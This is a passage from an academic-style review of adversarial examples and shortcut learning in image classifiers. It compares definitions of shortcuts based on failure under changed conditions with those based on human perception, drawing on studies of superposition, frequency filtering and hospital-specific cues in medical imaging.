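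Engstrom and colleagues reply that they did not mean that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also think Nakkiran's images support their view, because a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to fool other networks.

### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues then estimated how many adversarial images exploit predictive features and how many are "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one network. They trained four more copies of the network under attack and compared the copies' average answer before and after each perturbation. They scaled the difference so that 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as between two natural photographs, one from each class.

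For attacks limited to 1 grey level, 51.4% of the successful images scored below 0.05 on this scale, so most were probably bugs. The share fell to 32.3% at 3 levels, 10.4% at 5 levels and 0.1% at 8 levels. The smallest perturbations, which people are least likely to notice, therefore provide the least evidence about predictive features.

The two kinds of adversarial image also respond differently to small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes. After these changes, the network still gave ordinary adversarial images the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, but it did so only 3.9% of the time for images built with Nakkiran's method, and usually went back to the correct label.

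A training method called sharpness-aware minimization further separates the bugs from the predictive features. It favours network settings that keep working after small changes, and it removed most of the bugs at the smallest perturbation size. But it did not make the predictive features harder to change. An attacker still needed about 3 grey levels on average to change them, compared with about 13 for an adversarially trained network.

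This way of counting assumes that a weakness shared by several networks comes from a feature of the data. Research on how networks store features gives a reason to doubt that.

### Features that share the same neurons

Networks often represent more features than they have room for. One common ImageNet classifier, for instance, has to tell 1,000 categories apart using a list of only 512 numbers. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and more than 512 directions can't all be at right angles, so some of them overlap. Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

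$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the image, $v_i$ is its direction, and $v_j\cdot v_i$ measures how much two directions overlap. The sum is interference from other features. Ordinary photographs contain only a few features at a time, which keeps it small.

An attacker can greatly change a feature's reading by making small changes to many unrelated features. Suppose that a network's "cat" feature has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated features, and that the attacker can raise any feature by 0.1. Raising the cat feature itself adds 0.1 to its reading, while raising all 100 unrelated features adds $100\times 0.1\times 0.05=0.5$.

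Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed that compression alone can make a network vulnerable to attack. They used an artificial task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any perturbation. Each input contained some evidence for every class, and the correct class was the one with the most evidence. The network had to pass this information through a narrow layer. Attacks changed the network's answers while the correct class stayed the same. The similarity between these attacks and the best attack predicted by the theory was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In image classifiers with a similar narrow layer, successful attacks also had the structure that the theory predicts.

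Stevinson and colleagues also found that the share of attacks that worked on a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks arranged their features more similarly. Networks trained on similar data tend to arrange them similarly. An attack that fools several networks may therefore exploit a shared way of packing features instead of a non-robust feature in the photographs. That weakens the evidence from the five network designs, and the method of Crawford and colleagues may count too few bugs as a result. Stevinson and colleagues regard superposition as one sufficient cause of vulnerability and see their account as adding to the one based on features of the data.

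Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. More superposition made these networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, which they had to measure indirectly.

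Gorton and Lewis interpret the mislabelled training sets differently. They argue that a perturbation looks like noise because it acts on many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. In their account, a new network can still learn from the perturbation because it contains "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". Some of those circuits may respond to ears or whiskers in ordinary photographs. This would fit the entanglement that Springer and colleagues reported, but Gorton and Lewis did not test their explanation. If they are right, the mislabelled sets still show that perturbations contain predictive information, but not that the matching patterns in ordinary photographs are invisible.

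Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together. Elimadi gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint ones in all four conditions, while ordinary training kept all 100 in two of them. The task was to reconstruct the features, with no classes to predict, and "non-robust" meant faint. The faint features were 30 times weaker than the strong ones and so contributed 900 times less to the squared error, which meant that dropping them added little error. The result may help explain how networks discard non-robust features, but it is not evidence that such features predict anything in photographs.

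### Predictive patterns in unaltered photographs

Filtering experiments avoid this difficulty because no network is used to make the images. Yin and colleagues removed the broad shapes from photographs, so everything that remained was already in the originals. A classifier trained on what remained was right about half the time, compared with about 76% for the same type of network on normal photographs. With the opposite filter, which leaves only simple blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

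This is the most direct evidence that natural images contain predictive detail too faint for people to see. Engstrom and colleagues welcome it as another example of networks learning from data that look meaningless. But it covers only detail that amplification can make visible. It doesn't show that natural photographs also contain predictive patterns that would make no sense to people even when amplified.

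Wang and colleagues show eight CIFAR-10 photographs for which a normally trained network's prediction seems to depend almost entirely on fine detail. The network correctly classified each whole photograph and its high-frequency component, which is barely visible to people. It misclassified the low-frequency component, which looks almost the same as the original to a person. The researchers chose these eight as illustrations, so the examples don't indicate how often this happens.

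Other results in the same study suggest that broad patterns matter more than fine detail. Networks trained only on low-frequency components correctly classified 62% to 77% of unfiltered test photographs, far more than those trained only on high-frequency components. Ordinary networks also learned broad patterns first. After one pass through the training data, a network could correctly classify about 40% of the most heavily blurred training images. It learned finer detail later, as its training accuracy rose. On this evidence, fine detail mostly adds to what a network learns from visible shapes and colours.

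Ordinary networks can still come to depend on it. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), a normally trained CIFAR-10 network classified only 18.6% of severely blurred photographs correctly, while a network trained to respond mainly to low frequencies classified 78.3% correctly. The blurred photographs evidently contained enough information to classify most of them, but the normal network had not learned to do so from that information alone. Blurring this severe also removes detail that people can see, so imperceptible features can explain only part of the drop in accuracy. With a milder filter on larger photographs, accuracy fell by about 7% for the normal network and 1% for the other.

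Yin and colleagues think high-frequency detail and non-robust features are probably related, but their measurements show that they are not identical, so the two sets of experiments do not simply confirm each other. Adversarial perturbations computed for a normal network were spread about evenly across all frequencies, while those for an adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low ones. A normal network was also sensitive to noise at every frequency except the very lowest. Removing fine detail therefore does not remove all non-robust features, which is why methods that compress images to remove adversarial perturbations have failed as a defence.

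### How new the test photographs were

Nearly all these experiments used in-distribution tests. Such tests can rule out overfitting to individual training images, but researchers had used the CIFAR-10 test set for years and might have come to favor networks and training methods that suited it. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs that differs slightly from the original test set. The network trained with random targets scored 55% on it, compared with 63.3% on the original. The network trained with fixed targets scored 44%, about the same as on the original. Both networks did better on CIFAR-10.1 than their original scores would usually predict.

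The features are therefore not specific to one set of test images. But CIFAR-10.1 differs only slightly from the original, and the results show only that the features are predictive within the distribution. They don't show where the correlation comes from or when it would no longer hold.

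## Defining shortcuts by failure under a change of conditions

Under one definition, a feature is a shortcut if it predicts well on familiar data but fails when conditions change. Good results on new photographs from the same source therefore don't rule out a shortcut, because they don't show how long the pattern will keep working. In the papers that Bell and Wang coded, the most common objection to spurious correlations is that they may fail in this way. Whether people can see a feature has no bearing on whether it is a shortcut under this definition.

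### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues explain the idea with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The trained network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appear in other places, it does no better than guessing, because it had learned only where the shapes were, not what they looked like.

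They sort the rules a network might learn into four groups, each contained in the one before.

1. All possible rules. Most are useless, such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, since moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these only fit quirks of individual pictures and fail on new ones of the same kind.
3. Rules that also pass an in-distribution test. Shape works here, but so does position, and so does counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars.
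4. The intended solution, which also works on out-of-distribution tests. In this case it is shape.

A shortcut is a rule that belongs to the third group but not the fourth. Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position, so something outside the data has to determine which one is the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people often have firm expectations. If the pictures came from a game where only a piece's position mattered, position would be the intended solution and shape would be the shortcut.

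Geirhos and colleagues include the nearly invisible high-frequency patterns among their examples of shortcut features. Under the four groups, being invisible to people doesn't make a pattern a shortcut, so these patterns qualify only if they fail some out-of-distribution test. That test is probably an adversarial attack, which they describe as a test on the worst possible out-of-distribution data for a given model. They cautiously take a successful attack as a sign of "something akin to shortcut learning".

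### A definition relative to intended conditions

Geirhos and colleagues give no formula, but it is possible to reconstruct one from their account. Let $D_0$ be the distribution of the training data, and let $S$ be a set of distributions, one for each condition in which the designer intends the model to work. A feature $f$ is a shortcut relative to $S$ if, for some $\rho>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_0}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho\qquad\text{and}\qquad \inf_{D\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ \le\ 0$$

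The first condition is the usefulness condition of Ilyas and colleagues. The second requires that the feature's lowest correlation with the label, over all the intended conditions, is zero or less. (The feature keeps its training scale throughout.)

Non-robust features are a special case. An attacker who may add any permitted change $\delta\in\Delta(x)$ to each image turns the training distribution into a distribution of altered images. Let $S$ contain every distribution that an attacker could produce in this way. Since the attacker can pick the most damaging change for each image separately, the lowest correlation over $S$ is the average of the worst cases:

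$$\inf_{D\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ =\ \mathbb{E}_{D_0}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the quantity that decides whether a feature is robustly useful. For a useful non-robust feature it is below zero, so every such feature is a shortcut relative to this $S$. (The reconstruction also covers a feature whose worst-case average is exactly zero, which counts as robust under the original definition.)

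Calling every non-robust feature a shortcut assumes that the designer wants the model to work under attack. That assumption is reasonable for a filter that screens uploaded photographs for banned content. It is less clearly reasonable for a program that reads scans directly from a hospital's scanner, where a change of scanner or patients is more likely than an attack.

Published definitions also leave this choice open. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) adopts an earlier definition by Makar and colleagues, in which a shortcut is an easily represented input feature whose association with the label changes under "relevant distribution shifts". Deciding which shifts are relevant amounts to choosing $S$.

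### An invisible scanner pattern

Suppose a hospital has two scanners, and the first leaves a pattern in its images that nobody can see. Each scanner has handled 500 patients. The hospital sends its sicker patients to the first scanner, so 400 of the patients there have the disease, compared with 100 at the second. The rule "first scanner means disease" is right about 400 sick patients and 400 healthy ones, which is 80% of the total. If the feature is +1 for the first scanner and −1 for the second, its correlation with the disease is 0.6.

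A second hospital has the same two scanners but assigns patients to them at random, and half the patients at each scanner have the disease. The rule is right 50% of the time and the correlation is 0. In a third hospital, the first scanner serves the healthier patients, so 20% of its patients have the disease and 80% of the other's do. The rule is right 20% of the time and the correlation is −0.6.

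For comparison, suppose doctors also know of a visible sign in the lung that gives the right answer 75% of the time in all three hospitals, for both sick and healthy patients.

| Rule | First hospital | Second hospital | Third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scanner means disease | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Visible sign means disease | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If $S$ contains only the first hospital, the scanner pattern is not a shortcut. If $S$ contains either of the others, it is.

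Suppose the two cues err independently of each other. In the first hospital, the scanner pattern multiplies or divides the odds of disease by 4, while the visible sign multiplies or divides them by 3. When the two disagree, the scanner pattern therefore determines which diagnosis is more likely. The most accurate classifier for this hospital gives the same yes-or-no answers as one that ignores the lung entirely. In the second hospital, it would be right only half the time, although the visible sign is still there in every image.

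The two definitions give different results for the third hospital, where the link is reversed. The definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* doesn't count the pattern as a shortcut there, because the pattern still adds information in deployment. Somebody who knew about the reversal could read the pattern backwards and be right 80% of the time. The reconstructed definition does count it as a shortcut, which seems better, because a classifier that kept applying the old rule would be wrong about four patients in five.

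Real camera traces behave in much the same way. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* used 730 pairs of photographs, each showing the same scene once through a modern smartphone and once through an older digital camera. Each network received one photograph and searched for its partner. Some networks almost always succeeded when the other candidates came from the partner's type of camera, but succeeded less than 85% of the time when those candidates came from the same type of camera as the first photograph. Only the relation between the traces and the right answer changed between the two tests, since the scenes stayed the same.

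### Pneumonia and the hospital it came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, report a real case similar to the scanner example. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

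Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. A model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test. Within each hospital, the joint model did about as well as a model trained only there: 0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and 0.733 against 0.750 at the NIH. So most of the apparent gain from pooling the data came from telling the hospitals apart.

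To check this, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
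| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the models did on data from the same hospitals, but they did no better on data from Indiana. Training on sets where pneumonia rates differed between hospitals may even have made the models worse there, though this is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the estimates have wide margins of error.

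Some of the cues that identified the hospital were easy to see. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left and right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. But a network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suspect subtle differences in how each hospital takes, processes or compresses its images. Within Mount Sinai, a network also separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the images, so at least some of the cues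 were visible but had been overlooked.

In Indiana all the images come from one hospital network, so a pattern that identifies Mount Sinai can't separate sick patients from healthy ones. Indiana corresponds to the second hospital in the scanner example. The joint model still scored well above 0.5 there because it had also learned something about pneumonia, so it makes more sense to apply the definition to features than to whole models.

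The problem persists in larger models. Pathology foundation models, which are trained on huge collections of tissue images and then adapted to many tasks, store information about where each image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) finds this in every model it covers, and traces many wrong cancer classifications to images of other cancers from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy from all but one of those models. Learning the source can improve a model's accuracy on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, because each site code stands for one combination of institution and cancer type, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out. A model that recovered the code could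 identify the cancer type without examining any tumour, and no in-distribution test on the archive would count that as an error.

### Every feature fails somewhere

The definition needs some limit on $S$. If $S$ contained every possible distribution, then for any rule that is ever wrong, it would include a distribution made up only of images the rule gets wrong. The rule's accuracy there would be zero, so every fallible rule would be a shortcut, including recognising a cat by its ears.

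Even with ordinary test sets, the same feature can pass one and fail another. The frequency shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found do this on corrupted photographs and on paintings. In an extreme case, one classifier recognised 66% of ordinary photographs of window screens, but 94% of them after the researchers deleted about 95% of the frequencies. The remaining pattern was enough for the classifier, and the rest of the picture reduced its accuracy.

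Categories with such shortcuts also did better than others under an adversarial attack, probably because small perturbations hardly disturb texture. The attack was simple, and stronger ones might give a different result. Still, the result suggests that a pattern can be a shortcut relative to a set that contains paintings but not relative to one that contains small perturbations.

Presumably, $S$ should contain the conditions in which people will use the system. This makes the definition relative, but intuitive judgements about which features are "real" are also relative, and less openly so. A wildlife survey doesn't need a classifier that recognises paintings of zebras, but a museum search engine does. The same texture feature could therefore be acceptable in the survey and a shortcut in the search engine, without any disagreement between the people running the two systems.

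### Designers rarely name the conditions

In practice, few developers write down $S$. Geirhos and colleagues concede that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people use machine learning for them. They propose three requirements for a good out-of-distribution test: a clear shift, a well-defined intended solution, and difficulty for most current models. The third requirement makes sense for a benchmark, because researchers learn little from a test that every model passes. But it would be an unfair way to choose $S$, because selecting conditions in which current models fail almost guarantees that the features they use will look like shortcuts.

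Listing conditions is easier than writing down the solution, which goes some way towards answering the worry about formalising. A hospital can list its sites, scanners and patient groups, even if no doctor could write a complete rule for spotting pneumonia in an array of pixels. Such a list will have gaps, but two researchers who disagree about a feature could at least compare their lists, and may find that they disagree only about what the system is for.

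A list still leaves open how much each condition should count. The reconstructed definition looks only at the worst one, so a single unusual hospital can turn a feature into a shortcut. In the scanner example, suppose a share $p$ of all patients comes from the first hospital and the rest from the second. The scanner rule is right more often than the visible sign if

$$0.80\,p+0.50\,(1-p)\ >\ 0.75$$

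which holds when $p$ is above five sixths. A designer who cared only about the total number of correct diagnoses would then choose the scanner rule, shortcut or not. The patients of the second hospital would get diagnoses no better than a coin toss, which is the reason to look at the worst case in medicine. The cut-off at zero is also somewhat arbitrary. A feature whose correlation drops from 0.6 to 0.05 is not a shortcut by the formula, but it is almost useless in the new condition, and a developer might prefer to set a higher minimum.

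### Failures that come late, or never

Suppose the first hospital replaces both scanners after five years. Until then, the scanner rule passes every test on the hospital's own patients. If the set of conditions includes the new machines, the rule was a shortcut from the start, but nobody had an image that could have shown it.

This objection applies more to using the definition to detect shortcuts than to the definition itself, since a feature can be a shortcut before anyone finds out. Developers can also expose some failures early by testing a model at outside hospitals, as Zech and colleagues did, or by scanning the same patients on two machines. It is fairly clear what to vary for a visible cue such as grass. The definition is hardest to apply to imperceptible cues, because nobody knows in advance whether to change the scanner, the compression or something else.

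Automated methods help a little. The frequency search by Wang and colleagues takes about 220 hours on one graphics processor for all of ImageNet, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours for an earlier method. Geirhos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell two datasets apart, much as the pneumonia study did with hospitals, which can reveal a shift that people miss. If the classifier succeeds, that shows the datasets differ, but not that the difference would make any particular feature stop predicting well.

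A harder problem is a cue that works everywhere but is of little use. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A classifier could learn to detect the tube, and this might work at every hospital. But it would miss patients who have not been treated yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

The definition can deal with this if $S$ includes untreated patients as a separate condition, because a doctor learns nothing about them from the tube. It has more trouble with a classifier that learns that portable X-rays are more likely to show pneumonia. Patients too ill to travel to the radiology department get portable X-rays, so the link may hold wherever hospitals follow that practice. Zech and colleagues warn that models which use it could generalise well and still have "limited clinical utility". The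 doctor already knows that the patient is very ill. Adding more hospitals to $S$ won't reveal this problem, because it isn't one of instability.

### Non-robust features in corrupted medical images

Non-robust features fail under adversarial perturbations by definition, but we need experiments to find out whether they also fail under changes that nobody designed to be harmful. Mouton and colleagues studied five sets of small medical images, including the tissue images they used to compare normal and adversarial training. The table shows results for that set, PathMNIST, beside those for OctMNIST, which contains retinal scans. The scores are balanced accuracies, which give every category equal weight.

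| Images and training | Ordinary test images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, normal | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, normal | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 percentage points across the five sets, but raised it on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points in most of the sets. The normal networks could have learned the same robust features, which evidently survive corruption better. Their poor results on corrupted images suggest that fragile features outweighed the robust ones, as the scanner pattern outweighs the visible sign.

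Mouton and colleagues also trained networks only on non-robust features, using perturbed photographs with random target labels. These networks scored 59.24% on ordinary PathMNIST images, where guessing gives 11%. On corrupted images, most of the networks did only slightly better than chance. Relative to a set $S$ that contains these corruptions, most of the non-robust features are therefore very nearly shortcuts. Some probably are shortcuts, since the scores are averages over many corruptions and accuracy on the worst corruption can't be higher than the average.

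PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, is the exception, because adversarial training did not give the best results on its corrupted images. The network trained only on non-robust features scored 81.62% on ordinary images, where guessing gives 50%, and continued to do well on corrupted ones. Some features may be easy for an attacker to reverse but hold up under noise and blur, because an attacker picks the single worst change and noise rarely comes close to it. Another possible explanation is that random target labels let some robust information leak into the training set, as Goh showed can happen with CIFAR-10. This information would survive corruption.

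The experiment has other limits, most of which Mouton and colleagues point out. Software produced all the corruptions, and the study has no images from a new hospital or a new scanner. The networks were not trained on corrupted images, although developers often include some, and doing so could have narrowed the gap. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so they lacked much of the fine detail that a radiologist or a full-sized network would use. The results are good evidence that non-robust features are fragile under blur and noise, but much weaker evidence about the changes a clinic would meet.

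### A change of learning method

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept the kind of images fixed and varied how a network learns from them. Besides ordinary training with labels, they used three methods that learn without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise.

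Li and colleagues used the techniques of Ilyas and colleagues to build one training set with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. Each of four learning methods then learned a representation from each set, and a simple classifier used that representation to sort pictures into categories. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches with the original photographs, and reported the lowest of the four ratios for each set. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they help only within one way of learning.

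Under this section's definition, that conclusion doesn't follow. The correlation $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]$ depends on the images and their labels, not on the method a developer uses. Methods differ in whether they pick the feature up. When a network is trained to fill in missing parts of a picture, getting a faint pattern wrong adds very little to its error, so training does little to make it represent the pattern. A faint but genuine sign of disease could therefore fail this test just as badly as a scanner pattern.

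Li and colleagues argue that truly useful features, such as those people use, should work for many ways of learning. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern added to training images so that a classifier associates it with a category. However, networks trained on non-robust features can classify untouched photographs, where a backdoor pattern predicts nothing, and this weakens the comparison.

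The results matter more for the earlier dispute about what perturbations contain. Attacks on one labelled-data network usually fooled others with different designs, but they rarely fooled networks that had learned by another method, and vice versa. A contrastive network trained on non-robust features from another contrastive network reached 60% accuracy, while a network trained on them with labels reached 19%. This much dependence on the training method would be surprising if perturbations exploited only patterns in the photographs. It fits better with the idea that they also exploit how a network stores its features. Attacks can still transfer between methods, though. When the researchers simplified the contrastive attack, a labelled-data network's accuracy under it fell from 70% to 33%.

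A change of training method would belong in $S$ in one situation, when a developer trains a network with one method and passes its features to systems trained with another. That developer has reason to want features that still work after the transfer.

### When adversarial training makes a classifier worse

Adversarial training doesn't help with most changes in conditions, which suggests that non-robust features aren't the main cause of failure under those changes. In photographs with artificial fog, it reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. Fog lowers contrast and adds a smooth haze, so it mostly affects the low frequencies. Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to fine and medium detail and more dependent on the broad patterns that fog disturbs.

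Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained classifiers on five collections of images and found that they relied on backgrounds more than normally trained ones did. Suppose a classifier has to identify an animal standing on grass, and an attacker can change each image by only a fixed total amount. The attacker can put all of that change into the animal if the classifier uses only the animal, but has to divide it between the animal and the grass if the classifier uses both. Training against such an attacker therefore rewards a classifier for using the grass, even though the grass is a poorer guide to what the animal is.

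The effect is weaker when the limit applies to each pixel separately, because the attacker can then alter the grass without having to alter the rest of the image less. In the mathematical model that Moayeri and colleagues analyse, a classifier under this kind of limit relies on the background only if the background features are large enough to withstand the permitted change. Relying on the background even improved accuracy under attack when the link between background and category also held in the test images.

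So a classifier can become more robust to tiny perturbations by relying more on the textbook shortcut, which everyone can see. Engstrom and colleagues agree that limited pixel changes are a very small part of what a model should withstand, and they expect a wider range of changes to reveal more non-robust features. If that range included fog and unfamiliar backgrounds, people could easily see some of those features.

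## Defining shortcuts by human perception

Some researchers object to a classifier that recognises cats by a pattern no person could point out, even if the pattern has never failed. Defining shortcuts by human perception gives them grounds for this objection, while defining shortcuts by failure does not.

The perceptual definition has two versions. Under the *visibility test*, a useful feature is a shortcut if people cannot perceive it. Under the *human-use test*, it is a shortcut if people would not use it for the task, whether or not they can see it. People can hardly use what they cannot perceive, so nearly every shortcut under the visibility test is also a shortcut under the human-use test. The exceptions are faint influences like those that Veerabadran and colleagues measured. Some features are shortcuts only under the human-use test. For example, anyone can see a telltale pixel that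 marks each category, but nobody would sort photographs by it.

### Who comes close to the view

Researchers more often imply these tests than state them. Jo and Bengio (2017) come close to the visibility test in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, where they contrast surface patterns with high-level concepts. They used Fourier filters to make datasets with the same concepts but different surface patterns, and a network's results differed by up to 28% between test sets. But this gap is evidence that the network fails when conditions change, which would be just as worrying if everyone could see the patterns. In their 2019 study of high-frequency components, Wang and colleagues call alignment between models and people "arguably paramount".

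The human-use test has more support. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label "elephant". They object that a rule based on texture alone fails to capture object recognition "as it is understood for human vision". Yue and colleagues, in a 2023 paper quoted by Bell and Wang, define a spurious correlation as one that people would not identify as a rationale for the prediction.

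The most exact version comes from a later study with the same first author as the high-frequency work. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward learning human-aligned cross-domain robust models by countering misaligned features*, define misaligned features by their poor match with what a data annotator considers similar. They imagine two rules that both fit the training data, one that people use and one that relies on misaligned features. With high probability, a model's errors on new data then stay within a limit:

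$$\text{error on new data}\ \le\ \text{training error}+c+\text{sampling allowance}$$

Here $c$ is the share of training images that the model classifies correctly but would misclassify after some change to the misaligned features. Suppose a model misclassifies 20 of 1,000 training images and classifies another 300 correctly only while their backgrounds stay the same. The limit is 2% plus 30%, plus the allowance for a finite sample.

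Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that whatever a model gets right by the human rule carries over to the new data. This is reasonable for recognising cows on beaches. But if doctors' rule worked only at their own hospital, a model that copied it perfectly could have $c=0$ and still fail elsewhere. The theorem favours human features because it assumes they are dependable, whereas the failure-based definition measures dependability directly.

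### The argument from labels

One argument for the visibility test starts from the way people make datasets.

1. People assigned the labels by looking at the images.
2. The label therefore depends only on what people can see.
3. An invisible feature is therefore at best a stand-in for whatever the label describes.
4. A model should not rely on stand-ins, so an invisible feature is a shortcut.

In 2019, Wang and colleagues wrote the first half of this as a formula. They split an image $x$ into a low-frequency part $x_l$ and a high-frequency part $x_h$, and assumed that people perceive only $x_l$ while a network perceives both. If $\mathcal{H}$ stands for the person who labels the images, then

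$$y=f(x;\mathcal{H})=f(x_l;\mathcal{H})$$

A network that learns to predict $y$ from the whole image may still use $x_h$. Wang and colleagues stress that the patterns in $x_h$ can hold for new images too.

Their assumption about perception is only roughly true. They also tested a network that finds objects in pictures, and its score fell from 35.6% to 27.5% on low-frequency versions. But the filter had also removed some visible detail, and they point out that some objects in these blurred versions may be unclear to people as well.

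In many collections of everyday photographs, people assigned the labels by looking at the images, but other labels come from a biopsy, a later outcome or a record. A hospital might label a tissue slide by whether the cancer came back, a retinal photograph by the sex in the patient's file, or a heart trace by a rhythm disorder found in another recording. Such labels can depend on things nobody can see in the image or trace, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

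Even when people label by eye, they choose from categories that someone else set. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person holding up a fish. It is labeled "tench" because the 1,000 categories include that fish but not "person" or "angler". Someone free to choose any label might well have chosen "angler".

The argument also passes too quickly from the label to the thing it describes. Suppose labellers confuse two similar breeds of dog in 10% of photographs. A coat texture too fine for them to see identifies the breed correctly in 95%, and its errors are independent of theirs. The texture then agrees with the labels in

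$$0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.10=86\%$$

of photographs. By the labels, a classifier that used the texture would be wrong 14% of the time, and one that copied the labellers exactly would never be wrong. By the actual dogs, the error rates are 5% and 10%. Which classifier is better depends on whether the task is to predict the label or the breed. Geirhos and colleagues remark that reproducing a dataset's labels is of little interest in itself, since a lookup table could do it.

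If the label depends only on the visible content, though, an invisible feature tells nothing more about the label to someone who knows that content completely and knows how people label it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* requires a spurious feature to add information during training that the core feature lacks. Oddly, if the core feature is everything people can see, an invisible feature isn't spurious by that definition. It can help only a classifier that extracts the visible content imperfectly, as all real classifiers do.

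In some datasets, a feature that people cannot perceive is a proxy for something else, but that alone does not make it a shortcut. Doctors accept a raised temperature as evidence of infection, although it is also a proxy. The strength of such evidence depends on how consistently the proxy occurs with what it indicates. People can easily see grass, but a classifier that uses it as a proxy for cows can miss a cow on a beach.

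### The argument from similarity

Another argument is that a classifier should give the same answer for two images that look the same to people, and non-robust features can make it give different answers. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon", because the features behind them are fragile only under a "human-selected notion of similarity".

Which feature is non-robust can depend on what counts as a small change. The two measurements used earlier to illustrate non-robust features average ±0.02 and ±1, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. When an attacker shifted each by 0.04, only the first measurement's correlation with the label reversed. If the attacker instead shifts each by 1.5 times its own standard deviation, the first measurement's correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.22 and the second's falls from 0.71 to −0.35, which makes the second the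 non-robust feature on the same data.

Adversarial training builds one such choice into the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues analyse classes that follow bell curves, where an ordinary classifier weights each independent measurement by its average divided by its variance $\sigma^2$. They prove that adversarial training, for small enough attacks, leaves the averages alone but replaces each variance with

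$$\sigma_r^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

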